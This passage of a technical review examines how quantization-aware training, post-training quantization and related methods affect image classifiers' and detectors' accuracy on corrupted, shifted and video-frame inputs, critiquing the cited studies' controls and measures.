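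The apparent sevenfold speed-up on CIFAR-10 is a misleading guide to deployment, because all the networks, including the dense one, ran in a format that stores the position of every nonzero weight. That format suits sparse networks but is very inefficient for dense ones. Ordinary dense routines would almost certainly process far more than 200 small images a second on this card, and perhaps more than 1,423. The researchers caution that the figures depend on the software and batch size and are not latencies for edge devices.

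AdaSAP's speed-ups are more useful in practice, because removing channels leaves smaller dense layers. Bair and colleagues also combined it with HALP, which chooses channels by how much time removing them saves. At 2.6 times the dense ResNet-50's speed, AdaSAP scored 75.37% on clean images and 37.93% on ImageNet-C, compared with 74.46% and 35.03% for HALP alone. Its ImageNet-C score was still 4.5 points below the dense network's. At 1.6 times the speed, AdaSAP lost only 0.04 points on clean images and 0.83 on corrupted ones.

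## Low-bit networks trained with quantization in the loop

Quantization-aware training (QAT), like sharpness-aware training, trains a network to tolerate changes to its weights. In QAT, these changes come from the rounding that a low-precision chip will impose. On ImageNet, networks trained this way with 4 to 8 bits roughly match full-precision ones on clean images. They lose about one percentage point more on corrupted images, but it is unclear how much of that comes from low precision rather than the extra training.

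### Training through a rounding step

Rounding interferes with training, because a slight change to a weight of 0.35 almost never moves it to a different grid point. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the network would learn nothing. The usual remedy has four steps:

1. Keep a full-precision copy of every weight.
2. Round the weights and activations, and run the network with the rounded values.
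3. Compute the gradients backwards through the network as if the rounding had not happened.
4. Use those gradients to update the full-precision copy.

Step 3 is called the straight-through estimator. With $x$ for the original value, $\hat{x}$ for the rounded one and $L$ for the loss, it sets

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\approx\begin{cases}\partial L/\partial\hat{x} & \text{if } x \text{ lies inside the clipping range}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

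On a 4-bit grid with a spacing of 1/7, a weight of 0.35 rounds to 2/7, which is the value the network uses. If each update lowers the full-precision copy of the weight by 0.02, the rounded value stays at 2/7 for six updates. The seventh lowers the copy to 0.21, which rounds to 1/7. Without the full-precision copy, rounding would erase each small update before the next one could add to it.

The estimator is crude. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* that at very low precision, a weight near a rounding threshold can flip back and forth between two grid points, which makes training unstable.

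### Three ways to set the grid

The three methods in the main robustness experiment differ mostly in how they choose the range of the grid. DoReFa, from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, fixes it in advance. It limits activations to between 0 and 1 and rounds them to $k$ bits with

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^k-1)\,x\big)}{2^k-1}.$$

For weights, it first applies the tanh function, which compresses large values, and rescales the results to fit the grid.

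*PACT* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed upper limit for activations with a limit $\alpha$ that each layer learns. With 2 bits, DoReFa's grid is 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, while PACT's grid with $\alpha=2$ is 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2. An activation of 1.7 becomes 1 under DoReFa, an error of 0.7, and 2 under PACT, an error of 0.3. But PACT's steps are wider, so an activation of 0.45 has an error of 0.22 under PACT and 0.12 under DoReFa. Only activations above $\alpha$ contribute to its gradient, while a penalty on large values pushes $\alpha$ down. PACT quantizes weights with DoReFa's method.

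Learned step size quantization (LSQ), from Esser, McKinstry and colleagues (2019), in *Learned Step Size Quantization*, learns the spacing $s$ of the grid for both weights and activations. Inside the clipping range, it uses the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\hat{x}}{\partial s}=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)-\frac{x}{s}.$$

If $s=1$, a value of 2.1 gives a derivative of −0.1 with respect to $s$, and a value of 2.4 gives −0.4. Values near a rounding threshold therefore have the most influence on the spacing, which makes sense because a small change in $s$ can move them to another grid point. For activations, learning $s$ or $\alpha$ describes the same grid, since $\alpha=(2^k-1)s$, so the difference between LSQ and PACT is that LSQ also learns from unclipped values.

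All three methods fit the network to its training images. PACT and LSQ also fit the quantization grid to those images, and the grid stays the same when the network classifies foggy ones. Song and colleagues describe activation quantization as sensitive to such shifts.

### Clean and corrupted accuracy at each precision

*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the three methods to four ImageNet networks at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. The networks were ResNet-18, ResNet-50, RegNetX-600M (designed through an automated search) and MobileNetV2 (a compact network for phones). All low-bit versions of a network started from the same full-precision parent. The paper tested the networks on all 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities.

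Twelve of the 48 networks failed to train, including every 2-bit RegNetX-600M and MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2 with DoReFa failed even at 8 bits. The training setup probably caused some of these failures. Xiao and colleagues' 2-bit ResNet-18 with PACT reached only 2.61% clean accuracy, while Esser and colleagues list 64.4% for the same combination.

The table gives the results for most versions of ResNet-50 and all the working versions of MobileNetV2. The last column, in percentage points, is calculated from the accuracies.

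| Network | Method | Bits | Clean | Corrupted | Difference in excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Full precision | 32 | 76.63% | 40.37% | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | LSQ | 8 | 77.54% | 40.06% | 1.22 |
| ResNet-50 | LSQ | 6 | 77.36% | 40.04% | 1.06 |
| ResNet-50 | LSQ | 4 | 76.99% | 39.48% | 1.25 |
| ResNet-50 | DoReFa | 4 | 76.81% | 38.87% | 1.68 |
| ResNet-50 | PACT | 4 | 76.80% | 38.53% | 2.01 |
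| ResNet-50 | LSQ | 2 | 69.83% | 29.64% | 3.93 |
| MobileNetV2 | Full precision | 32 | 72.62% | 33.19% | 0 |
| MobileNetV2 | PACT | 8 | 72.70% | 32.40% | 0.87 |
| MobileNetV2 | PACT | 6 | 72.52% | 32.05% | 1.04 |
| MobileNetV2 | PACT | 4 | 70.41% | 29.70% | 1.28 |
| MobileNetV2 | LSQ | 8 | 72.40% | 32.06% | 0.91 |
| MobileNetV2 | LSQ | 6 | 72.05% | 31.72% | 0.90 |
| MobileNetV2 | LSQ | 4 | 70.32% | 29.92% | 0.97 |

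At 4 bits, ResNet-50 gains a little accuracy on clean images but loses 0.9 to 1.8 points on corrupted ones, so testing only on clean images would miss the loss. MobileNetV2 loses more than three points on corrupted images, but about two of those are ordinary accuracy loss that would also show up on clean images.

All 36 networks that trained successfully were less accurate than their parents on corrupted images, and all 36 lost more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones. This result is more consistent than most of the pruning results. The 36 comparisons are not independent, though, because the networks came from only four parents.

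The 2-bit results again depend heavily on the choice of measure. Xiao and colleagues write that 2-bit networks lose far more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones, and give ResNet-18 with DoReFa as an example. They divide the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy, and this ratio rises from 53.87% to 62.61%. In percentage points, however, the network loses only slightly more on corrupted images (9.48) than on clean ones (8.75). The 2-bit ResNet-50 supports their claim better, losing 10.73 points on corrupted images and 6.80 on clean ones.

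### Is low precision to blame?

Something other than rounding seems to cause about one point of these networks' extra loss on corrupted images. Loss caused by rounding should shrink as the grid gets finer. The average extra loss across the four designs falls from 1.43 points at 4 bits to 1.07 at 6 bits, but it is still 1.06 at 8 bits, where the grid is about four times as fine as at 6 bits.

The most likely cause is the extra training. Ten of the eleven 8-bit networks beat their parents on clean images, probably because of the further training on clean images rather than the rounding. That training could also have reduced the parent's tolerance of corruption. The experiment didn't include a control for this, such as a full-precision network trained for the same additional time. Rounding the parent to 8 bits without retraining and running it on ImageNet-C would be a useful check that takes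 even less compute.

For an engineer with a fixed amount of memory, the choice of network matters much more than an extra percentage point of lost accuracy. A 4-bit ResNet-50's weights take up roughly 12.8 megabytes and an 8-bit ResNet-18's take up 11.7, but with LSQ the ResNet-50 classifies 39.48% of corrupted images correctly and the ResNet-18 only 31.70%. Choosing the larger network at lower precision doesn't help at 2 bits, where ResNet-50 (29.64%) does slightly worse than a 4-bit ResNet-18 (30.95%) of about the same size. This may be because the 2-bit ResNet-50 was poorly trained, since it reached only 69.83% on clean images, while Esser and colleagues got theirs to 73.7%.

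Compact networks tend to lose more accuracy when quantized to very few bits. In Esser and colleagues' experiments, moving to 2 bits lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for ResNet-18 and by 14.0 points for SqueezeNext, a network designed to use very few weights.

### Which corruptions hurt most

Xiao and colleagues report that impulse noise is the most harmful corruption for three of the four designs, glass blur is the most harmful for MobileNetV2, and brightness is the least harmful for all four. For ResNet-18, this ranking has little to do with quantization, since the full-precision version also scores lowest on impulse noise (19.76%), second lowest on glass blur (21.88%) and highest on brightness (60.05%). Compared with clean images, impulse noise lowers the low-bit versions' scores by an average of 53.2 points and the full-precision version's score by 51.3 points.

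(The same effect appears as a decrease of 76.32% in the full paper, relative to clean accuracy, and as about 50% in Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models*, a shorter early version that evidently counts percentage points.)

To measure the effect of quantization, we subtract each low-bit network's accuracy from its parent's. The next table shows the results for ResNet-18 with LSQ. The last three columns show points lost, so a negative number is a gain.

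| Images | Full-precision accuracy | Loss at 8 bits | Loss at 4 bits | Loss at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.06% | −0.25 | 0.54 | 5.09 |
| Contrast | 34.32% | 2.60 | 3.67 | 8.40 |
| Pixelate | 39.59% | 2.30 | 3.60 | 9.00 |
| Defocus blur | 28.34% | 2.43 | 3.33 | 7.55 |
| Fog | 36.78% | 1.92 | 3.00 | 8.24 |
| Impulse noise | 19.76% | 1.42 | 2.22 | 7.06 |
| Glass blur | 21.88% | 0.85 | 1.09 | 3.26 |
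| Shot noise | 23.86% | 0.41 | 0.78 | 6.07 |
| Brightness | 60.05% | −0.20 | 0.65 | 5.97 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.88% | −0.33 | 0.09 | 6.03 |

Low-bit quantization hurts performance on different corruptions than pruning does. Pruning ResNet-50 to 90% sparsity hurt it by far the most on the three kinds of noise and did almost no extra harm on contrast. The 4-bit ResNet-18 lost the most on contrast, pixelation, defocus blur and fog under all three training methods, and lost at most one point on Gaussian noise. Testing a low-bit network only on noise could therefore miss most of the problem.

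Reduced contrast and fog both make the parts of a picture more alike, which might bunch the activations into a small part of the quantization grid. This would explain why the losses grow from 8 bits to 4, but it can't explain most of the 4-bit loss, because well over half of that loss is already present at 8 bits on each of these four corruptions.

Xiao and colleagues rank ResNets above RegNetX-600M and MobileNetV2 for accuracy on corrupted images. ResNet-50 does score higher than both, but ResNet-18 scores lower than both at 8 bits.

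### Decoding and resizing

A classifier's accuracy also depends on the software that decodes each JPEG file and resizes the image before it reaches the network. A phone may use a different library for these steps from the one used in training, which changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Xiao and colleagues tested three decoders and eleven resizing methods from two common libraries, Pillow and OpenCV.

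The choice of decoder hardly mattered. For every version of ResNet-18, the three decoders gave accuracies within 0.3 points of each other. Resizing mattered much more, as these results for ResNet-18 with LSQ show:

| Resizing method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear | 70.21% | 70.73% | 69.82% | 65.01% |
| OpenCV, area | 70.71% | 70.73% | 69.76% | 64.95% |
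| OpenCV, bilinear | 70.82% | 69.67% | 68.71% | 63.58% |
| OpenCV, Lanczos | 70.21% | 67.09% | 66.51% | 61.56% |
| OpenCV, nearest neighbour | 69.21% | 66.05% | 64.74% | 59.44% |
| Standard deviation over all 14 settings, in points | 0.53 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.05 |

The 8-bit network scores 4.7 points lower with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of blending several, than with its best setting. The full-precision network varies by at most 1.7 points. A mismatch in resizing can therefore do more harm than going from 32 bits to 4, and avoiding it has no downside. Xiao and colleagues advise preparing images on the device the same way as in training.

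The table casts doubt on their view that quantization causes this instability. The standard deviation is nearly as high at 8 bits as at 2, then falls by more than two-thirds at full precision, and finer rounding would not produce that pattern. With bilinear resizing, the full-precision network also does better using OpenCV, while all the low-bit ones do better using Pillow. This would happen if the low-bit networks had been retrained on images resized differently from those used to train their parent. If so, the different resizing might also explain some of the point lost on ImageNet-C.

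### Flickering predictions

A camera that films continuously has another problem, which is that the label may change from one frame to the next. Xiao and colleagues measured this with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture gradually brightens, tilts, blurs or otherwise changes. The flip probability is the share of consecutive frames that receive different labels:

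$$\mathrm{FP}=P\big(f(x_j)\neq f(x_{j-1})\big).$$

ResNet-50's predictions flip more often at lower precision. Its flip probability is 0.072 at full precision, and with LSQ it is 0.079 at 8 bits, 0.086 at 6, 0.111 at 4 and 0.207 at 2. Over 30 frames, that is about two label changes at full precision, three at 4 bits and six at 2 bits. The 4-bit network changes labels 54% more often than the full-precision network even though its clean accuracy is slightly higher, so neither clean nor corrupted accuracy reliably indicates how stable the predictions are.

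The increase in flip probability is largest in sequences where the image changes most gently. When the image gradually brightens, 4-bit LSQ raises ResNet-18's flip probability from 0.039 at full precision to 0.102. Under shot noise, it raises it only from 0.207 to 0.212. One plausible reason is that coarse quantization turns smooth changes in the image into sudden jumps in the activations, while shot noise already makes the full-precision network's predictions change often.

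A flip may change a wrong label to the correct one, and a network that gave every frame the same wrong label would get a perfect score of zero. The measure is still useful for a robot or a car that acts on each prediction as it arrives.

### The opposite trend under attack

The result was reversed for adversarial attacks. A 2-bit ResNet-18 trained with DoReFa withstood every weak attack on 5.55% of the images, compared with 1.30% for its parent. However, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* notes that studies of this question have produced conflicting results. The two kinds of robustness can differ because coarse rounding may erase an attacker's tiny changes, or hide the gradients that guide the attack, without helping the network recognize an object in fog.

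### Newer tests on unfamiliar kinds of picture

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets OOD*, tested QAT on a different kind of shift. They trained ResNet-50 on some styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches, and tested it on styles it had never seen, such as clip art. On DomainNet, the largest of their three datasets, LSQ lowered accuracy as follows:

| Precision | Familiar styles | Unseen styles | Difference in excess error |
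|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 62.04% | 40.95% | 0 |
| 8 bits | 60.97% | 39.10% | 0.78 |
| 5 bits | 60.43% | 38.46% | 0.88 |
| 4 bits | 60.95% | 39.14% | 0.72 |

The extra loss is close to that on ImageNet-C, and again it doesn't depend on the number of bits. The full-precision network trained for 15,000 steps and the low-bit ones for another 50,000, once more with no full-precision network trained for the extra steps as a control. Two separate experiments therefore suggest that long retraining, rather than rounding, causes much of the extra loss at moderate precision.

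On PACS, a much smaller dataset, 4-bit LSQ lowered accuracy on unseen styles from 85.29% to 57.40%. Accuracy on familiar styles also fell, by 16 points, so the quantized training itself seems to have worked poorly here. In contrast, Esser and colleagues found that 4-bit LSQ lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points.

An earlier paper, *QT-DoG*, reached the opposite conclusion, that QAT can improve accuracy on unseen styles. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) accepts that finding and explains it by flatness, arguing that a network trained with rounded weights settles where small changes to the weights do little harm. Jiang and colleagues instead cite evidence that quantization makes minima sharper, and attribute the disagreement to the starting weights. *QT-DoG* started from a network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, which may resemble the supposedly unseen test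 pictures. When Jiang and colleagues switched to such a network, 4-bit accuracy on PACS's art images rose from 51.07% to 76.51%. Such a resemblance could explain the increase, but so could a better starting point for quantized training. Another difference between the studies is that *QT-DoG* quantized only the weights and not the activations, which are the part of the network most exposed to unfamiliar images.

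Jiang and colleagues' remedy, FQAT, combines LSQ with a form of sharpness-aware training. The two objectives can push the quantization grid's spacing in opposite directions, so FQAT sometimes lets only the sharpness-aware objective adjust it. At 8 bits on DomainNet, FQAT reached 41.27% accuracy on unseen styles, compared with 40.95% for the full-precision network. Adding sharpness-aware training to LSQ without the special treatment of the spacing reached 41.10%, so that treatment added only 0.17 percentage points, though it helped more on PACS. The full-precision network had no sharpness-aware training, which weakens the comparison with FQAT, as it does AdaSAP's comparison with its dense network.

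QAT also works on vision transformers, at least on clean images. *StableQAT* (2026) replaces the straight-through estimator with a more stable gradient. With this method, Swin-T's accuracy goes from 81.0% at full precision to 81.98% at 4 bits and 75.86% at 2 bits. The smaller DeiT-T falls from 73.8% to 73.08% at 4 bits and 56.31% at 2 bits.

Two other papers test low-bit transformers on ImageNet-C, but both quantize after training. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026), a 6-bit transformer that adapts to the test images scores lowest on contrast (37.46% at the highest severity) and glass blur (40.64%), and higher on impulse noise (47.26%). Impulse noise is therefore not the worst corruption for every low-bit network. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports substantial losses on corrupted images when a small DeiT is quantized to 4-bit weights without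 retraining.

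## Four-bit quantization after training

The main uncertainty about low-bit training is whether the extra training causes part of the loss on corrupted images. Post-training quantization (PTQ) avoids this uncertainty because it skips that training. With 4-bit weights, a network can keep almost all its accuracy on clean images and still lose several points on noisy or low-contrast ones. In a large vision transformer, 4-bit activations did far more harm than 4-bit weights.

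### Why activations are the harder part

Weight-only quantization stores the weights in 4 bits but converts them back to a higher precision before multiplying. This saves memory but not computation. Quantizing the activations too is faster because the chip can multiply small integers. However, static post-training quantization then has to fix each layer's activation range in advance, using calibration images that are normally clean.

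Suppose a layer's activations run from 0 to 6 on the calibration images. A 4-bit grid has 16 levels, so its spacing is $s = 6/15 = 0.4$, and rounding moves a value inside the range by at most 0.2. A noisy image then produces activations of 7.2 and 10 in the same layer. Dividing by 0.4 gives 18 and 25, the clamp replaces both with 15, and multiplying by 0.4 turns both into 6. The errors are 1.2 and 4, and the next layer receives the same value for both activations. An 8-bit grid with the same range would also turn both into 6.

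Weight-only quantization can't fail in this way, because the activations keep their values and the weights are the same for every image. Corruption can still increase the effect of rounding the weights if it makes activations larger. In the earlier 4-bit example, a weight of 0.35 became 0.286, an error of 0.064. That error changes the layer's output by 0.39 when the activation is 6 and by 0.64 when it is 10. The change grows in proportion to the activation, without the sudden cut-off that clipping causes.

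Corruption can also make activations smaller. If low contrast keeps the same layer's activations between 0 and 1.6, the layer uses only five of its 16 levels.

### What happens in a vision transformer

In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee tested ViT-B, a large vision transformer, at several precisions. They used 5,000 images with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. Weights and activations have the same number of bits in each row, and the last column is calculated from the accuracies.

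| Precision | Clean | Corrupted | Difference in excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.3% | 55.6% | 0 |
| 8 bits | 84.1% | 54.4% | 1.0 |
| 6 bits | 82.7% | 47.7% | 6.3 |
| 4 bits | 82.9% | 47.3% | 6.9 |
| 3 bits | 76.8% | 28.4% | 19.7 |

The 8-bit network loses one point more on corrupted images than on clean ones, about the same gap as in the 8-bit networks that were quantized during training. Retraining seemed the most likely cause of the gap in those networks, but this network was not retrained. Rounding may therefore explain more of the gap than the earlier evidence suggested, at least in transformers.

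The researchers used the quantization method PTQ4ViT for 8 and 6 bits but AdaLog for 4 and 3, so the 6-bit row understates how well a 6-bit network can do. The choice of method can matter more than two extra bits. The 6-bit network scores 54.8% on corrupted images with AdaLog, and the 4-bit network scores only 18.9% with PTQ4ViT.

Most of the loss at 4 bits comes from quantizing the activations. With AdaLog, the network scores 53.9% on corrupted images with 8-bit weights and activations, and 54.1% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Reducing the activations to 4 bits as well lowers the score to 47.3%.

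Four-bit quantization causes more mistakes on corrupted images because the full-precision network's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest logits, is smaller on them. The margin falls from 3.78 on clean images to 2.05 on corrupted ones, so the same quantization error changes more labels. At 4 bits, the network gets 3.2% of clean images that it had classified correctly at full precision wrong, and 11.9% of corrupted ones. Clipping does not explain this difference. In the last four of the network's 12 blocks, the 4-bit version clips 0.90% of activations on clean images and 0.82% on corrupted ones, and the total quantization error changes by only about 3%.

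Shrinking activations may add to the problem. At 6 bits, about a fifth of the channels in those blocks lose at least half a bit of resolution under corruption, so their values span at most 71% of their usual range. Clipping can happen, as the example shows, but the measurements suggest that narrower margins and unused quantization levels are more likely causes. The measurements cover only the late blocks of one network, and convolutional networks could behave differently.

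In *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a linear model with squared-error loss, quantizing to $n$ bits increases the loss on shifted images by an amount proportional to $1/2^{2n}$. Going from 8 bits to 4 would multiply that increase by 256. As stated, the result compares the quantized and unquantized models only on shifted images, so it doesn't prove that quantization does more harm there than on clean ones.

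ViT-B loses much more accuracy on noise than on contrast, unlike the 4-bit ResNet-18 in the low-bit training experiment. Its 4-bit version is less accurate than its 8-bit version by 12.0 points on snow, 10.6 to 11.5 points on the three kinds of noise, and 4.2 points on contrast. The two versions use different quantization methods, which could affect this pattern.

### Recti-Q and its repair

In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) convert only the weights of trained networks to 4 bits. They use Half-Quadratic Quantization, which needs no calibration images, and then train a small correction to recover some of the lost accuracy. The table gives their results for DeiT-small, a vision transformer with about 22 million weights, on clean ImageNet and four corruptions at severity 5. The last two columns are in percentage points.

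| Images | Full precision | 4-bit weights | With correction | Lost | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.85% | 78.94% | Not reported | 0.91 | |
| Contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | 36.52% | 5.62 | 2.68 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | 29.30% | 4.30 | 0.42 |
| Shot noise | 30.36% | 26.30% | 26.67% | 4.06 | 0.37 |
| Impulse noise | 32.82% | 28.92% | 29.19% | 3.90 | 0.27 |

Quantization causes an extra loss of 4.7 points on contrast and 3.0 to 3.4 points on noise. At 3 bits, clean accuracy falls to 73.6%, and average accuracy over the four corruptions falls from 34.0% at full precision to 12.1%.

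The correction works on the classifier head, the last layer, which turns a list of features $u$ into one logit per class. If $W_q$ is the quantized head, the corrected logits are

$$z=\Big(W_q+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)u .$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the features to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into an adjustment for each class. The rest of the network stays frozen. In the main experiments $r = 64$ and $\alpha = 16$, so the product $BA$ is multiplied by $1/4$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the quantized network's predictions.

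This is called a low-rank correction because $BA$ has far fewer adjustable numbers than a full matrix. DeiT-small has 384 features and 1,000 classes, so $A$ and $B$ together have $64 \times (384 + 1{,}000) = 88{,}576$ entries, while the full head has 384,000 weights. The correction adds 0.34 megabytes. (The 6-kilobyte version advertised in the abstract uses $r = 4$ on a task with only seven classes.)

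Training takes five passes through 5% of ImageNet's training images, about 64,000 clean photographs. The loss is cross-entropy, with an optional distillation term that uses the full-precision network as the teacher. Because the correction is trained without corrupted images, any improvement on noisy or low-contrast images has to carry over from clean ones.

### How strong is the evidence?

The loss on these four corruptions is a poor guide to the average loss, because Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues selected them as the worst cases at the highest severity. They don't give an average over all 15 corruptions. ViT-B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations loses only about 1.5 points more on corrupted images than on clean ones, averaged over all the corruptions. ViT-B is larger and its quantization used calibration images, and either difference could explain its smaller loss.

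The networks are also only partly 4-bit. Converting every weight from 32 bits to 4 would shrink the file to roughly an eighth of its size, but DeiT-small shrinks from 84.17 megabytes to 26.16, nearly a third of its original size. About a fifth of its weights therefore seem to have stayed at full precision. Converting all of them might do more damage.

Quantization barely changed ResNet-50. The "4-bit" version takes up 91.02 megabytes, compared with 97.79 for the original. Storing only the final layer's 2,048 × 1,000 weights in 4 bits would save about 6.8 megabytes, which matches the difference. Another ResNet-50, trained for a task with seven classes and hence a tiny final layer, takes up 90.03 megabytes both before and after quantization. The software apparently skipped the convolutional layers, so ResNet-50's loss of 0.15 points on impulse noise is almost no evidence of how convolutional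 networks perform with 4-bit weights.

The correction raised this ResNet-50's accuracy on impulse noise from 19.68% to 27.04%, more than seven points above the full-precision network. Quantization had lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points, so retraining the head must have done more than repair that loss. The same training might well have helped the full-precision network just as much.

The same correction was not trained for the full-precision network. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from repairing quantization damage. If full-precision DeiT-small also gained 2.68 points on contrast, for example, the gap between it and the 4-bit version would still be 5.62 points. The correction may still be worth using, since it adds little overhead and improves accuracy on every corruption in the table, but the gains on noise are under half a point.

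On sketches, a style it hadn't seen in training, DeiT-small lost 4.02 points after quantization, although its accuracy on familiar styles didn't change. The correction recovered 1.17 points. With the correction, DeiT-tiny slightly beat its full-precision version on cartoons and paintings. These recoveries are probably slightly too high, because Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tried three settings for the distillation term, and in all four cases where they report each setting, the headline result is the one that did best on the unseen style. Without a teacher, the correction gained only 0.08 points on sketches.

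They also argue that quantization distorts the features themselves, because a correction that used only the final logits did not improve accuracy on sketches. This evidence is thin. It comes from one network on one image style, and the network's accuracy was identical to two decimal places with and without the correction, so the correction may have learned nothing.

### Does it matter which images set the range?

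If ranges fixed on clean images cause problems, better calibration images might help. Two 2023 studies varied the calibration set, but neither tested the resulting networks on corrupted images.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the quantization 50 times with different random calibration images. Average accuracy varied little, at 88.0% (standard deviation 0.21 points) for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 4-bit weights and activations, and 70.2% (standard deviation 0.07 points) for a 6-bit MobileNetV2 on ImageNet. Accuracy on individual classes varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 2.5 points on ImageNet.

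The ImageNet figures are less serious than they look because each class has only 50 test images. One image changes a class's accuracy by two points, so a standard deviation of 2.5 points is little more than one image. The CIFAR-10 figures are smaller but more reliable, because each class has 1,000 test images. As with 8-bit quantization of ResNet-50, accuracy on individual classes can change while the average stays stable, but the changes here are modest.

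Increasing the calibration set from one image to 32 reduced the standard deviation of MobileNetV2's average accuracy from 0.38 to 0.06 points, but increasing it further to 1,024 made little difference. Adding randomly generated noise images to the set lowered average accuracy, and some classes lost far more than the average. Taking half the images from a single class hardly affected average accuracy but changed the accuracy of individual classes.

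The same study compared two ways of setting the activation range on the 4-bit ResNet-20. Setting it to the largest activation in the calibration images, which avoids clipping them, gave 79.6% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for a range that minimized the squared error and clipped some activations. The wider range spaces the 16 levels too far apart. Leaving extra room for the large activations of corrupted images would therefore lower accuracy substantially at 4 bits. On the 6-bit MobileNetV2, which has four times as many levels, the wider range lowered accuracy by only half a point.

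*Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly, 2023) tested larger changes to the calibration set with AdaRound, which uses the calibration images to learn whether to round each weight up or down. The table gives ImageNet accuracy averaged over eight runs. ResNet-50 and ViT have 4-bit weights and activations, and MobileNetV2 has 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

| Calibration images | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT |
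|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training set | 61.3% | 65.3% | 31.3% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 64.2% | 67.1% | 27.3% |
| Photographs unlike ImageNet's | 66.0% | 67.1% | 26.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 18.1% | 37.5% | 12.8% |
| White noise | 6.9% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Yvinec and colleagues conclude that these methods are robust to the choice of calibration images. That is fair for the two convolutional networks as long as the images are natural photographs, and unfamiliar photographs even improved both networks. But ViT lost four to five points, and calibrating on digits or noise ruined ResNet-50's accuracy. With 8-bit activations, calibrating a ResNet on such extreme images lowered accuracy by only about 1.2 points, so the 4-bit activations seem to be the fragile part here too.

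Calibrating on white noise hardly hurt ViT, which is the oddest result. It suggests that a calibration set's resemblance to real photographs poorly predicts how well it works, so adding foggy or noisy pictures to the set won't necessarily make a network better at classifying such pictures.

### Object detectors with degraded calibration images

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested that remedy in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*. They quantized five sizes of the object detector YOLO12 to 8 bits. For each size, they calibrated one version on 1,000 clean images and another on an equal mix of clean and degraded ones. The next table shows how much mean average precision each clean-calibrated version lost compared with full precision. The losses under noise are calculated from the paper's percentages.

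| Size | Clean images | Low noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.034 |
| Small | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Medium | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| Large | 0.027 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Extra-large | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.062 |

Under noise, each 8-bit detector loses a larger percentage of its clean score than its full-precision version does, so the paper concludes that 8-bit detectors are consistently more sensitive to noise. The absolute loss from quantization does not consistently increase with noise. Under medium noise, quantization lowers the scores of the nano, small and large detectors by less than it does on clean images. The smallest detectors already score so low under this noise that there is little room for a further drop, with even the full-precision nano version falling to about 0.165. Under low noise, the loss from quantization is larger than on clean images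 for four of the five sizes, which better supports the paper's conclusion.

Calibrating on degraded images made almost no difference to most of the detectors. The extra-large detector's score improved only under medium noise, from 0.340 to 0.362. With either calibration set, it scored about 0.455 under low noise and 0.442 under blur. Its relative loss still fell from 12.5% to 9.6% under low noise and from 15.1% to 12.2% under blur, because mixed calibration lowered its clean score from 0.520 to 0.503.

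Dynamic quantization, an alternative tested in the paper, recalculates the activation ranges for each image, which should prevent clipping under corruption. Its results match full precision to four decimal places for all five sizes. Even 16-bit storage changed some of those decimals, so the 8-bit conversion may not have taken effect, and we can't tell from this experiment whether dynamic ranges help.

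On an Nvidia RTX 2070, the 16-bit detectors were slightly faster than the 8-bit ones at every size and lost almost no accuracy on clean or degraded images.

### Adapting to corrupted images as they arrive

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to the images it is classifying, without labels. Most methods use gradient descent, which is poorly suited to quantized networks because, as Deng and colleagues point out, rounding blocks the gradients and computing them takes a lot of memory. TENT, a well-known method, needs 5,165 megabytes for 64 images on a full-precision ViT-B, while classification alone needs 819 megabytes.

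Their own method, ZOA, estimates the gradient by running the network twice. It classifies the images once with the current adjustable parameters $\theta$ and once after adding a small random change $c\,\epsilon$. If the entries of $\epsilon$ are all 1 or −1, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+c\,\epsilon)-L(\theta)}{c}\,\epsilon .$$

The loss $L$ is low when the network is confident and its activations have the same means and spreads as on clean images. If, for example, a change with $c = 0.02$ lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.9, the estimate is $-5\epsilon$, and the update moves the parameters in the direction of $\epsilon$.

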